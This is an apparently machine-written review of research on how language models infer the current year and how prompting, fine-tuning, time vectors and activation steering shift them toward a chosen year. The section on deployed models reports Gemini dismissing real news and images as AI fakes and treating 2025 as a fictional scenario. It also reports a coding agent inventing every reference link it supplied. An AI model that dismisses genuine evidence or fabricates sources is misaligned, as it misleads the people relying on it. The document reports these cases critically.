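Each edit changed what it targeted but had little effect on what the other targeted. The edit to tense came within six years of every target year, but the model still gave the year as 2022 or 2023 when asked. The study reports no attempt to apply both edits to one model or to combine the edit to tense with a system prompt. Either combination might well do what no single method did.

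Shifted fine-tuning looks better than prompting for a few future years. It never moved the switch earlier than 2020, though, so its near miss for 2017 is probably a coincidence. The later targets need a closer look, because a single switching year can hide a lot. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore also score the whole range of years. For a target year c, the right tense is past for every year before c and present or future from c onwards, and the score is

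average over all years y of −log p(right tense for y)

Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave both tenses equal probability would score 0.69. The edits to tense scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The fine-tuned models for 2029, 2041 and 2058 scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52, so they did worse over the whole range than a model with no preference between the tenses, even where their switching year was close to the target.

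The same score suggests that the switching year may understate a prompt's effect. When the prompt named 2223, the model with ordinary fine-tuning switched at 2023. If it had preferred the present or future tense for all 200 years from 2023 to 2222, its score would have been at least 0.39 (200 × 0.69 ÷ 351). Its score was 0.30, so it must have preferred the past tense for some of those years. It may have been following the prompt, or it may just be erratic about years that people seldom write about.

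The failure is also less complete in other models. The researchers repeated the prompting test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family. Qwen 3.5 27B, one of the two largest, stated the right year for every target and switched tense at exactly the right year for 53.3% of them. No other model reached 40% on tense. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Qwen 3.5 9B also stated every year correctly but scored only 1.1% on tense, and Gemma 3 27B did worse on both measures than Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 4B was better at tense (39.9%) than at stating the year (23.1%). In most of these models, the year the model states often differs from the year its tense implies, but a prompt can shift tense a long way in at least one of them. Nobody has published the same test on the much larger models that most people use.

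### What tense leaves out

Two further tests by van Adrichem and colleagues count against the idea that the associative year is what the model "really" assumes, whatever year it states.

One test replaced the year with an event. A model that drew on a general sense of the present should treat a coming event as future even when the prompt names no year. The researchers used 29 phrases, including "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in February 2026, more than two years after OLMo 2's data ends. All the versions of OLMo 2 they tried preferred the past tense throughout, for events before and after the cutoff, probably because sentences beginning with "During the" and an event mostly describe something that has already happened.

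The other test asked for the latest case of something that recurs. A model that names Pyeongchang as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics is answering as if it were some year from 2018 to 2021. Across 18 such facts, each worded three ways, the base models gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff 4% of the time, an outdated answer 81% of the time, and a made-up answer the remaining 15%. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the prompts. Their answers to the rest were closer to the cutoff but still didn't point to one year.

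So a model can switch tense at 2023 and still name the prime minister of 2016 as the current one. Tense indicates roughly when the training text ends, but it poorly predicts which of several old facts the model will give by default. The study did not test whether changing the tense affects anything else, such as working out someone's age or deciding whether a news report is plausible.

### Dates in deployed models

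Companies that run chatbots mostly deal with the problem by supplying the date. Anthropic does this in the system prompt at the start of every conversation in its apps. The published prompt has a placeholder that the app replaces with the current date and time. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), which contains the June prompt, gives January 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. Apart from that cutoff, the prompt's instructions about dates match those in the November prompt for Claude Opus 5. In both, Anthropic tells the model not to confirm or deny claims about events after its cutoff unless it can check them by searching.

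Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that the placeholder appears only once in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a few lines from the end. That position saves money because a provider can store and reuse the computation for a prompt only up to the first thing that changes, such as the time.

Developers who use a model through a company's programming interface may get no date, or one they didn't ask for. Anthropic states that updates to its app prompts do not apply to its programming interface. OpenAI evidently inserted a hidden date for GPT-5. When Willison (2025) asked that model for the current date through the interface, without supplying one, it correctly answered August 15, 2025, and adding a system prompt made no difference. Developers complained about the practice on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI injecting a date into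 the prompt breaks evaluations*. It interferes with the research described here, because asking such a model for the year tests the hidden text, and telling it that the year is 2015 gives it two conflicting dates.

A model that isn't given the date can get the year wrong, and telling it the date in conversation doesn't always correct it. In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access to Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model had no pretraining data from 2025, and its replies kept giving the year as 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, its replies described them as AI-generated fakes and listed supposed giveaways in the pictures. Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With search on, the model found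 the date and produced an apology.

Missing data can't fully explain every case. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 report by Willison about Nano Banana, Google's image model. Willison asked it for key events of December 2024 and got the response that the date was in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025. Something other than the newest text must have determined the year the model assumed. Given the experiments with shifted data, the years in its post-training examples could be the cause, but Google has not published those examples.

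Other reports show a model accepting the date on the surface while reasoning as if it were false. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's post from April 2025, describes the model working on code and attributing dates in 2025, which it called "far in the future", to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, the model apologised, then described April 3, 2025 as about a year away. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, someone used Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The model did the editing, but the summary of its reasoning referred to "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". A test that only asked for the year would have missed this, since a model can give the right answer while treating it as part of a story.

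These are individual reports, mostly about one company's models, and they don't show how often the problem occurs. They fit the advice in Google's *gemini 3 prompting guide*, which warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. The guide's example is a prompt stating that crabs are fictional. A model whose training text ends in January 2025 can treat a true statement that the year is 2026 as the same sort of contradiction.

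Search corrects the error only if the model uses it well. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes asking Google's coding agent to convert a website to another format. The agent offered to add references about a current war, but it invented every link it supplied. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several good, recent links. The user guessed that Google had trained the two differently, but it is at least as likely that the app had a date and a search tool and the coding agent did not use them. Even a model with both has to write its own search queries, and a query containing last year's date will tend to return last year's pages. Tabbit's *google official structured prompting agent workflow* reproduces instructions that it attributes to Google for Gemini 3 Flash. They require the model to follow the supplied date when it writes a query, and they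 include the line "Remember it is 2026 this year."

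## Can fine-tuning make a model answer as of a chosen year?

When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples with shifted years, the models stated the new year but mostly kept their old verb tense. Fine-tuning more easily changes which year a model's factual answers reflect. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers. Its answers to other questions then matched 2022 much better, although neither the training examples nor the test questions gave the model a date. Llama 2 is now an old model, but this is still the main study of the method.

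### Earlier work with dated examples

Researchers already knew that the date of fine-tuning examples could matter a great deal. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One!*, tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on eight tasks, such as summarising news articles and predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. The largest effect came in a task where the model had to tell from a tweet whether the US politician who wrote it was a Democrat or a Republican. On a scale where 100 is perfect:

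- After fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2015, the model scored 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020.
- When the researchers first continued its pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020, its score on tweets from that year rose only to 50.8.
- When they fine-tuned it on labelled tweets from 2020 instead, it scored 78.0 on tweets from 2020 but 45.8 on those from 2015.

Models trained on older restaurant reviews did almost as well on newer ones. Extra pretraining helped on some tasks, but not always because of the text's date. A model fine-tuned to classify terms in the abstracts of scientific papers from 1980 to 1999 scored 57.2 on papers from 2010 to 2016. Further pretraining on scientific text added more than nine points, whether that text was old or new.

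GPT-2 came out in 2019, so fine-tuning it on the tweets from 2020 taught it about a year its original training data didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether fine-tuning could also bring out facts that a model had learned in pretraining but did not give by default.

### Questions whose answers keep changing

To see which year a model is answering for, Zhao and colleagues built TAQA (TemporalAlignmentQA), a set of questions whose answers change often. They took tables from a January 2024 copy of English Wikipedia and kept those with information for every year from 2010 to 2023. They had GPT-4 write questions about individual columns and took the answers from the tables. They told GPT-4 to leave out the year, which produced questions such as "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?"

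The researchers kept only questions that had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. That left 20,148 questions, with an average of nearly 16 different answers each. They used 10,148 for training, 1,000 for development and 9,000 for testing, and kept all questions from the same Wikipedia page in the same group. They also discarded nine in ten of the questions whose answers were numbers or very common, to stop a model from scoring well by repeating a frequent answer. They checked 200 questions by hand and found that 185 were correct. Most of the errors came from tables that did not really record dates, or from GPT-4 adding a condition that fixed the answer to one year.

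The scoring gives partial credit through a measure called F1. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct one, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The correct 2022 answer to "Who drives for the Mercedes Formula One team?" is Lewis Hamilton and George Russell. A model that answers with the 2021 pair, Lewis Hamilton and Valtteri Bottas, gets two of the four first and last names right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

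Zhao and colleagues derive three scores from this:

- Target-year F1 compares the model's answer with the correct answer for one chosen year.
- Maximum F1 over history compares it with the correct answer for every year from 2000 to 2023 and keeps the best result. A high score means that the answer was right at some time.
- Decayed F1 also looks at every year, but multiplies each result by 0.8 for every year between it and the target before keeping the best.

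If the target year is 2022 and a model gives an answer that was right only in 2019 and shares no words with any other year's answer, its target-year F1 is 0 and its maximum F1 is 1. Its decayed F1 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so an answer three years out of date gets about half credit. The Hamilton and Bottas answer has a higher decayed F1, 0.8, because it is only one year out of date.

Zhao and colleagues average each score over all the test questions and multiply by 100. Because partial matches earn points, the result is not the percentage of questions a model got right. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, yet it scored 17.1 on the 2022 answers, almost the same as Llama 2. It could not have known what happened in 2022, so its points must have come from answers that had not changed, partial matches and lucky guesses. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) reused the questions in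 *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* and noticed an extreme case in which almost any year since 2000 gets an F1 of about 0.5 when a question asks for the year of the latest awards ceremony.

### Three ways to reach the target year

The simplest method, time-aware prompting, does not change the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues added "as of year 2022, the answer is" after each question. They also preceded it with five other questions whose answers change over time, each paired with its 2022 answer. They drew several random sets of five from the 200 most popular training questions and kept the set that worked best on the development questions.

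Target-year fine-tuning changes the weights so that the prompt needs no date. Training a model on answers it has never learned can encourage it to make things up, so the researchers first selected which questions to train on. They used the prompt described above to sample ten answers to each training question from the model before fine-tuning it, and kept the 5,000 questions where the samples overlapped most with the correct 2022 answers. They then trained the model for two passes through these questions, with no year in the text.

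This method trains the model to give a 2022 answer to every question, even when it can produce only the answer that was correct in 2020. Adaptive fine-tuning instead chooses a target year for each question. The researchers sampled ten answers for 2022 and checked whether their overlap with the correct answer exceeded 0.7. If not, they tried 2021, then 2020, and so on, and trained the model on the answer for the latest year that passed. They also trained it to begin with a statement such as "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year 2020".

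### Results for the most recent years

The table shows how the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 did on the test questions when the target was 2022.

| Method | 2022 answers | Decayed score for 2022 | Best match in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Time-aware prompting | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Target-year fine-tuning | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 40.0 | 57.9 |

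Target-year fine-tuning raised the score on 2022 answers by 62%, or 10.7 points. Prompting raised it by 10.2 points without any training. The main advantage of fine-tuning is that it works when the prompt doesn't mention a date.

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was wider for 2021 than for 2022. Prompting raised the score from 19.8 to 25.9, while fine-tuning raised it from 19.8 to 29.2, so prompting achieved about two thirds of fine-tuning's gain. The 2022 results alone would understate the benefit of fine-tuning.

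In a separate comparison, the example questions accounted for most of the benefit of the 2022 prompt. Naming the year alongside examples unrelated to time ("What is the capital of France?") scored 24.4. Five examples with 2022 answers and no mention of the year scored 27.6, slightly more than the examples and the year together. The model can evidently pick up the intended year from a few answers. A developer could put such examples in a standing prompt and get much the same benefit without users naming a year, though every request would need a little more computation. The choice of examples might also matter, since Zhao and colleagues report results only for the best set they found.

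Adaptive fine-tuning did not clearly work as intended. The adaptive model's decayed score was 0.7 points lower than that of the model trained only on 2022 answers, even though falling back to a slightly older answer should improve that score in particular. It did have the highest score for matching any year, meaning that it gave answers that had been right at some point more often than the other models did.

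Adaptive fine-tuning is also attractive because the user learns which year an answer comes from. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often that year is correct, and there is some reason to doubt that it is reliable. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on up-to-date facts, first scoring only the answer and then also requiring the correct date. Requiring the date lowered performance by 21.7% on average on questions drawn from Wikipedia. None of those models had been adaptively fine-tuned, which might make the dates more accurate.

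Ordinary post-training did not by itself teach the model to prefer its newest facts. Tülu 2 70B, a version of Llama 2 that another group fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 16.2 on the 2022 answers, a point below the original.

### Model size and earlier target years

Fine-tuning to 2022 also worked on the two smaller versions of Llama 2. All the scores in this table are for 2022 answers.

| Llama 2 version | No alignment | Target-year fine-tuning | Adaptive fine-tuning |
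|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10.4 | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| 13B | 13.0 | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| 70B | 17.2 | 27.9 | 25.7 |

The largest model gained the most points, but it also started highest. Target-year fine-tuning raised the three models' scores by 69%, 58% and 62%, which gives no sign that larger models are easier to align. The 70B model's score for its best match in any year fell by half a point, while the 7B model's rose by two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more to forget because it knows more facts. Adaptive fine-tuning improved the best-match score for all three models.

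The researchers also fine-tuned the 70B model to other years and scored each version on the answers for its own target year. The 2019 version did best, and 2019 was the year the original model's answers already matched most closely. The 2010 and 2015 versions also did better than the 2022 and 2023 versions. The 2010 version scored 2.8 times as high on 2010 answers as the original model, partly because the original seldom gave 2010 answers.

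So it was easier to move Llama 2 back by more than ten years than to bring it fully up to its own cutoff. We would expect this if the training text contains little about the final year. Llama 2's data also stops in September 2022, so the model could not have learned about events in the last three months of that year, and could have learned little about 2023 beyond what people had announced in advance.

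The model's answers most often matched the answer for any year after it was fine-tuned to 2015. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the 2015 answers contradict the model's existing knowledge least, so training on them does the least damage, but they did not test this explanation.

Fine-tuning a model to answer as of an earlier year does not solve lookahead bias, because the later knowledge is still in the weights. Merchant (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, tries to remove that knowledge by fine-tuning two small models, one on the knowledge to remove, such as events after 2010, and the other on text representing what the large model should keep. The two models then adjust the large model's predictions without retraining it. Merchant reports that this removes both the wording and the substance of the later knowledge. A forecaster would still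 need to be confident that no later knowledge affected the predictions, which is much harder to show than a change in the model's default answer.

### Did the model already know the answers?

Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning activated knowledge the model already had rather than teaching it new facts. The prompting results strongly support this. Five examples in a prompt raised the 2022 score almost as much as fine-tuning did, and they cannot have taught the model the answers to 9,000 other questions. Most of the facts behind that gain must already have been in the weights. They do not report whether the two methods improved the same answers, so fine-tuning could still have added a few facts.

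The scores for matching any year fit the same explanation. After fine-tuning to 2022, this score barely changed, from 55.9 to 55.4, while the score for 2022 rose by more than ten points. The model gave answers that had been right in some year about as often as before, but that year was more often 2022.

The researchers also ran several controls, including one to check whether the model had merely learned to answer in the expected style. They fine-tuned it on TAQA questions with answers from randomly chosen years. This did not shift the model towards recent answers, so the 2022 dates in the real training set must have mattered.

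Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on Natural Questions, a widely used set of questions that people had typed into Google, and its answers moved towards 2017. They suspect that the set's creators drew on a lot of information from around that year. If so, any set of factual questions and answers may reflect a particular period, even if its users don't think about it. A developer who aligned a model to 2022 and then fine-tuned it on older questions could undo some of the alignment. The years in post-training data similarly affect the year a model states, but here the examples changed which facts the model gave.

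Another possibility was that the training questions revealed some of the test answers. For example, a training question about a 2022 tournament and a test question about the winning team might both name the winner. Drawing the training and test questions from separate Wikipedia pages makes this less likely but does not rule it out, so the researchers measured how similar each test question was to its nearest training question. The improvement was no larger for test questions that were more similar to a training question. It was larger for questions from popular Wikipedia pages, which makes sense if fine-tuning can only bring out facts the model had already seen often enough to learn.

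Their last argument is less convincing. They fine-tuned the 13B model on different selections of the training questions and compared its scores on 2022 answers:

- the 5,000 questions it could best answer already: 20.5
- the 5,000 most popular questions: 19.9
- all 10,148 questions: 19.8
- 5,000 random questions: 19.5
- the 5,000 questions where it was most confident of its answer: 19.5

Zhao and colleagues reason that if fine-tuning taught new facts, the full set or the most popular questions would have come out ahead. But the test questions come from different pages, so extra facts from the training pages would have helped little. The differences are also no more than a point, and the study reports no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. The full set was barely better than a random half of it, so a developer does not need a very large number of examples.

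Together, the prompting result and the controls are good evidence that Llama 2 already had most of the knowledge. They don't establish this for any individual answer, because Llama 2's training data is unpublished.

### When the model doesn't know

Other evidence supports training only on what a model knows, even if the choice of questions made little difference to the score. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tunes a model on a mix of facts it knows well and facts it doesn't, then tests it on other facts it knew well beforehand. Training on the unknown facts made the model forget some of what it had known. That would be a serious side effect for temporal alignment, which depends entirely on existing knowledge.

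*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of limiting fine-tuning answers to what a model already knows. In Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, such limits reduced the number of false statements and left general abilities largely intact. The most accurate method kept only claims that the model could recall consistently. Zhao and colleagues' practice of sampling ten answers and looking for a match is a rougher version of the same idea. The newer work therefore supports it, though the tests used general fine-tuning data rather than questions tied to a year.

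Choosing the right training questions does not stop a model from guessing later. Govindan and colleagues counted how often Llama 2 13B answered "I don't know" to 1,000 of the TAQA questions. It did so 110 times when the prompt named no year, 64 times when the prompt named 2022, and three times after fine-tuning to 2022. They suggest that the model may have become overconfident, but did not investigate further. A likely reason is that every training example has a definite answer, so none of them teaches the model to decline. Adding a few examples where declining is correct might help, but neither study tried this.

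This matters most for the newest facts, which a model is least likely to know. A user who asks about a recent appointment may be better off if the model admits it doesn't know than if it confidently gives a wrong name, but the F1 scores give "I don't know" no more credit than an invented answer.

### Later tests

Govindan and colleagues also provide the only published repeat of target-year fine-tuning that is easy to compare with the original. They used it as a baseline for a method that adjusts a model's activations while it runs. They fine-tuned the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in full and the 70B version with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

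On all 9,000 test questions with 2022 as the target, the methods ranked in the same order. The 70B model scored 13.0 with no year in the prompt, 16.0 when the prompt named 2022, and 17.7 after fine-tuning. But the gains were much smaller than in the original study. Fine-tuning added 2.4 points to the 7B model, 3.9 to the 13B model and 4.7 to the 70B model, compared with the 7.2, 7.5 and 10.7 that Zhao and colleagues found.

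LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because the two smaller models also gained less. Govindan and colleagues kept most of the original training settings but cut the batch size from 128 to 8 without retuning the other settings to suit. Their models also scored lower before any fine-tuning, which suggests some difference in the prompts or the scoring. The replication confirms that the method works on Llama 2, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

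It also agrees with the original on how much prompting helps. Govindan and colleagues tested a prompt that named the year but used examples unrelated to time. For the 70B model, this prompt achieved about two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning, almost exactly the same share as Zhao and colleagues' version.

Fine-tuning in these experiments took 10 to 15 minutes for the smaller models and half an hour for the largest, on one to three high-end graphics processors. But each fine-tuned model answers for only one year. A developer who wants several target years needs a separate copy for each, unless they can use a more flexible method such as time vectors, which store the change in weights from fine-tuning on a period's text.

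No study appears to have repeated target-year fine-tuning on a newer family of models, although the data for it exists. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) introduces ChronosAlign, a set of about 26,000 questions with answers for the years 2010 to 2025. The paper uses ChronosAlign and TAQA to study how small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models represent time internally, but does not fine-tune the models to a year. Target-year fine-tuning may well work on current models, since nothing about it is specific to Llama 2. The size of the benefit is harder to guess, because a model that already prefers its newest facts would have less to gain, while one that knows more about its final year would have more knowledge for fine-tuning to bring out.

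The original results have other limits. They cover only short answers to questions in English, and even the best score was below 30 out of 100. Many of the questions are obscure, and Govindan and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B answered fewer than a third of the test questions with an F1 above 0.5. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models that had only been pretrained, so it is unclear how well the change would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. They did not check whether the fine-tuned models stated a different year or changed their verb tense, and they did not test longer tasks, such as writing a report, where a model has to keep to one year throughout.

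They also did not test the fine-tuned models on prompts that contain old text. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that an outdated passage in the prompt often shifts a model towards older information, even when it may have learned something newer. A model aligned to 2022 could have the same problem when a user pastes in an article from 2018.

More recent work has concentrated on teaching models what happened after their cutoff. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff, then tested them on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the news. On events after the cutoff, five of the six models improved, and the average F1 score across all six rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. OLMo 2 7B gained the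 most, at 0.09, and Llama 3.2 1B got slightly worse. These results use the best of several training settings for each model, so they probably overstate the gains a little.

This is more encouraging than what Luu and colleagues found with GPT-2, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Five of the models also improved on events from before their cutoff, probably because most pages in a new crawl come from addresses that earlier crawls had already visited. But these improvements are averages, and the models also forgot a good deal. Across all their experiments, Öncel and colleagues estimate that a model lost about 0.6 previously correct answers for each one it gained.

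Continued pretraining also used far more data, about six billion tokens of text, while Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 short questions and answers. The news questions do not show whether the updated models would also give their newest answer when a question doesn't mention a year. A developer might need continued pretraining to add the facts and then target-year fine-tuning to make the model use them by default, but none of these studies tested the two together.

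## Can a period be located inside a model and strengthened?

To avoid fine-tuning a new copy of a model for every target year, researchers have tried to isolate the change a period makes inside the model, store it as a list of numbers, and add it at whatever strength they want. They have done this with both weights and activations. Both approaches have moved models towards a period, though mostly small models on narrow tasks.

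### Time vectors

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on text from a single year or month and then subtracted the original weights from the new ones:

τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

Here θ_pre is the set of weights after pretraining, θ_t is the set after fine-tuning on text from period t, and τ_t is the time vector. Adding the whole vector back to the original weights just reproduces the fine-tuned model. The subtraction is useful because a developer can combine vectors from different years without any more training. For two years j and k,

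new weights = θ_pre + α × τ_j + (1 − α) × τ_k

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose one weight is 0.50 after pretraining, 0.56 after fine-tuning on 2012 and 0.48 after fine-tuning on 2016. Its entries in the two time vectors are +0.06 and −0.02. To aim for 2014, set α to 0.5, which gives 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.52. To aim for 2013, set α to 0.75, which gives 0.50 + 0.045 − 0.005 = 0.54. The same sum applies to every weight in the model. (The pretrained weights cancel out, so this amounts to averaging the two fine-tuned models.)

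Nylund and colleagues tested three sizes of T5, a Google model from 2020, the largest with three billion weights. The main tasks were predicting news text, summarising news articles, and identifying the party of a tweet's author, as Luu and colleagues had done with GPT-2. Performance fell steadily as the test year moved away from the fine-tuning year, but at very different rates. On the tweets, scores fell by 7 or 8 points out of 100 for each year of distance. For the largest model, perplexity on news text rose by only about 0.5% a year.

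Vectors from neighbouring years were also more alike, and the similarity between two years' vectors was a fairly good guide to how well a model fine-tuned on one year would do on the other. The pattern was less regular for months. A model fine-tuned on one January did slightly better on other Januaries than on most other months, so a month's vector captures the season as well as the date.

### Years in between and years ahead

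The table shows how the largest T5 model did on the years between the first and last year of each dataset. The range was 2012 to 2016 for news and 2015 to 2020 for tweets.

| Model | News text (perplexity, lower is better) | Summaries (overlap with a reference summary) | Party of a tweet's author (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the first year | 13.92 | 38.6 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the last year | 13.84 | 35.1 | 69.7 |
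| Equal mix of the two | 13.77 | 38.9 | 77.7 |
| Best mix for each year | 13.75 | 40.1 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the tested year | 13.65 | 42.4 | 83.4 |

On the tweets, an equal mix closed more than half of the gap between the better of the two end-year models and a model fine-tuned on the right year. It closed about a third of the gap on news text and almost none on summaries. The best mixes look better, but the researchers chose them by their scores on the tested years, which a developer with no data from those years could not do.

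Averaging the tweet vectors for all the years does not produce a model that is good at every year. With the smallest T5, the averaged model scored 60.8 across the years, compared with 71.0 for the best single-year model and 78.5 for a model trained on all the years at once.

Nylund and colleagues adapted models to later years by analogy. A developer with labelled tweets from 2015 but only unlabelled tweets from 2020 can take the vector for the 2015 party task, add the vector for ordinary 2020 tweets and subtract the one for ordinary 2015 tweets. This helped the larger models most when the gap in years was wide, but the middle-sized model got worse on 2016 and 2017. The reported gains are also probably too optimistic, because the researchers tried 324 combinations of strengths for the three vectors and reported the best. Enlarging the original vector sometimes helped too, although that adds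 no information about the new year.

The analogy still needs text from the later year. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) worked without that text and chose all their settings using past data only. They tried averaging earlier models and extending the latest change in the weights forward in time. No method consistently beat using the most recent model. In one check, they used later data to choose how far to extend the change, and the best distance was often small or negative. These results are a serious objection to predicting a future model from past ones, but they matter much less for temporal alignment, where the target year is in the past and its text already exists.

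Time vectors have more recently been applied to search. In *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained document retrievers to prefer texts from a given year. They then mixed the vectors for 2018 and 2021 to handle questions about 2019 and 2020, and report that this improved results without retraining. However, a strong preference for one year worsened results for another. The retriever trained for 2018 scored 38.7 on questions about 2018, up from 31.3 for the standard version, but its score on questions about 2021 fell from 35.2 to 11.6.

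### Which weights hold the period?

Nylund and colleagues also took the smallest T5 fine-tuned on tweets from 2015, replaced some of its weights with those from the 2020 version, and tested it on tweets from 2020. The unchanged model scored 59.0 and the full 2020 model 80.0. The results for each part were:

- Replacing only the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token at the start, made no difference.
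- Replacing only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, raised the score to 61.0.
- Replacing only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, raised it to 61.7.
- Replacing everything except the embeddings raised it to 79.9.

The change between 2015 and 2020 is in the layers that process the text, but neither kind of layer contains much of it alone. Embeddings mattered more for predicting news text, where about half the improvement appeared only when the researchers also replaced the embeddings.

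Other work looks for narrower mechanisms. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identifies attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that help a model recall facts tied to a time. *PRISM Edit* (2026) separately traces how the words naming a subject and the words naming a time contribute to recalling such facts.

### Steering a model while it runs

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change a model's activations instead. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, did this for historical eras in English and Chinese. They used four models with 8 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. To find the direction for an era, they:

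1. gave the model a system prompt, called an Era Charter, that confined it to the era, and had it carry out 15 tasks, such as describing a wedding or explaining how to treat a fever;
2. averaged the activations at each layer over its responses;
3. subtracted the average from the same tasks under a modern charter, so that what the tasks had in common would cancel out.

The result is a direction v for each layer. Some versions also blend in average activations from real texts of the era, or fit a smooth curve through the eras so that a user can pick a point between two of them. As the model writes, the method replaces each activation h with

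h + λ × |h| × v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers when treated as vectors. With λ between 0.05 and 0.15, the push is 5% to 15% as long as the activation itself.

An and colleagues then asked questions such as "What were major inventions?" and dated the people and things named in the answers. The leakage rate is the share that came later than the target era, and the precision rate is the share from that era or earlier. With the most elaborate version, the Qwen model with only pretraining had a leakage rate of 26% and a precision rate of 61%. The simplest version worked best for Llama (19% leakage, 60% precision) and Gemma (26% and 74%). The elaborate version raised leakage to 42% for Llama and 45% for Gemma, so the smooth curve through time does not improve results in general.

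These figures are hard to interpret. By definition the two rates should add up to 100%, but they usually total less, possibly because answers that name nothing datable count as zero on both. The bigger problem is that the tables compare versions of steering only with one another and not with the Era Charter alone, so it is unclear whether steering works better than the prompt used to create it.

### Knowledge or style?

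The era directions clearly change style. Each one generally made a model better at predicting real texts from its own era, and steered answers came out in Classical Chinese or Shakespearean spelling. To test whether the directions also change knowledge, An and colleagues compared activations for the same statement worded in the style of different eras, and removed the main differences from the era direction. If the direction captured only style, what remained should have little effect.

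For the pretrained Qwen model, leakage under the most elaborate version fell slightly after this, from 19% to 17%. In Llama and Gemma, leakage rose under all four versions, in some cases only slightly. Some restriction on knowledge seems to remain without the old wording, but An and colleagues conclude that they could not fully separate the restriction from the wording.

The evidence from time vectors is less conclusive, because Nylund and colleagues did not ask the models dated factual questions. A model can get better at predicting the news of 2014 by learning its vocabulary, its topics or its facts. Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *TARDIS*. They steered the smallest of the year-tuned T5 models by adding the difference between average activations on text from the test year and on text from the training year. Accuracy rose by up to 19.2%, but on the party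 task the average rose only from 69.4% to 71.7%. When the task was to name an article's publisher, the best setting pushed the model away from the test year.

Their explanation is that pushing towards the test year helps when the mix of correct answers has changed, for instance if more of the tweets now come from one party. Pushing towards the training year makes unfamiliar wording look more like the model's training data. A higher score after steering towards a year may therefore just mean that the model guesses the more common answer more often.

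In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) found a curve in Llama 2 7B's activations that follows the release years of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. Adding a point on this curve to the activations made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the chosen year. The effect varied with the layer and the target year, and there was none from layer 20 onwards. Changing the date a model gives for a song is different from making it answer questions as of that year.

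In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) tried to reduce lookahead bias in larger and newer models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features that people can often interpret. On old prediction-market questions, they compared cases where a model chose the favourite at the time with cases where it chose what later happened. Strengthening features linked to choosing the favourite reduced hindsight in other forecasts. In one example, they asked a model which firms Microsoft would want to buy as of January 2021. Activision Blizzard, which Microsoft agreed to buy a year later, appeared in seven of eight ordinary answers and in three of eight answers given with the features strengthened.

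Suppressing the features linked to hindsight had no effect. In the steered example, the Activision deal still appeared in the model's reasoning, but the model disregarded it because the deal was not known in January 2021. The prompt still supplies the date, and Merchant and Levy describe the effect of steering as better obedience to instructions about dates.

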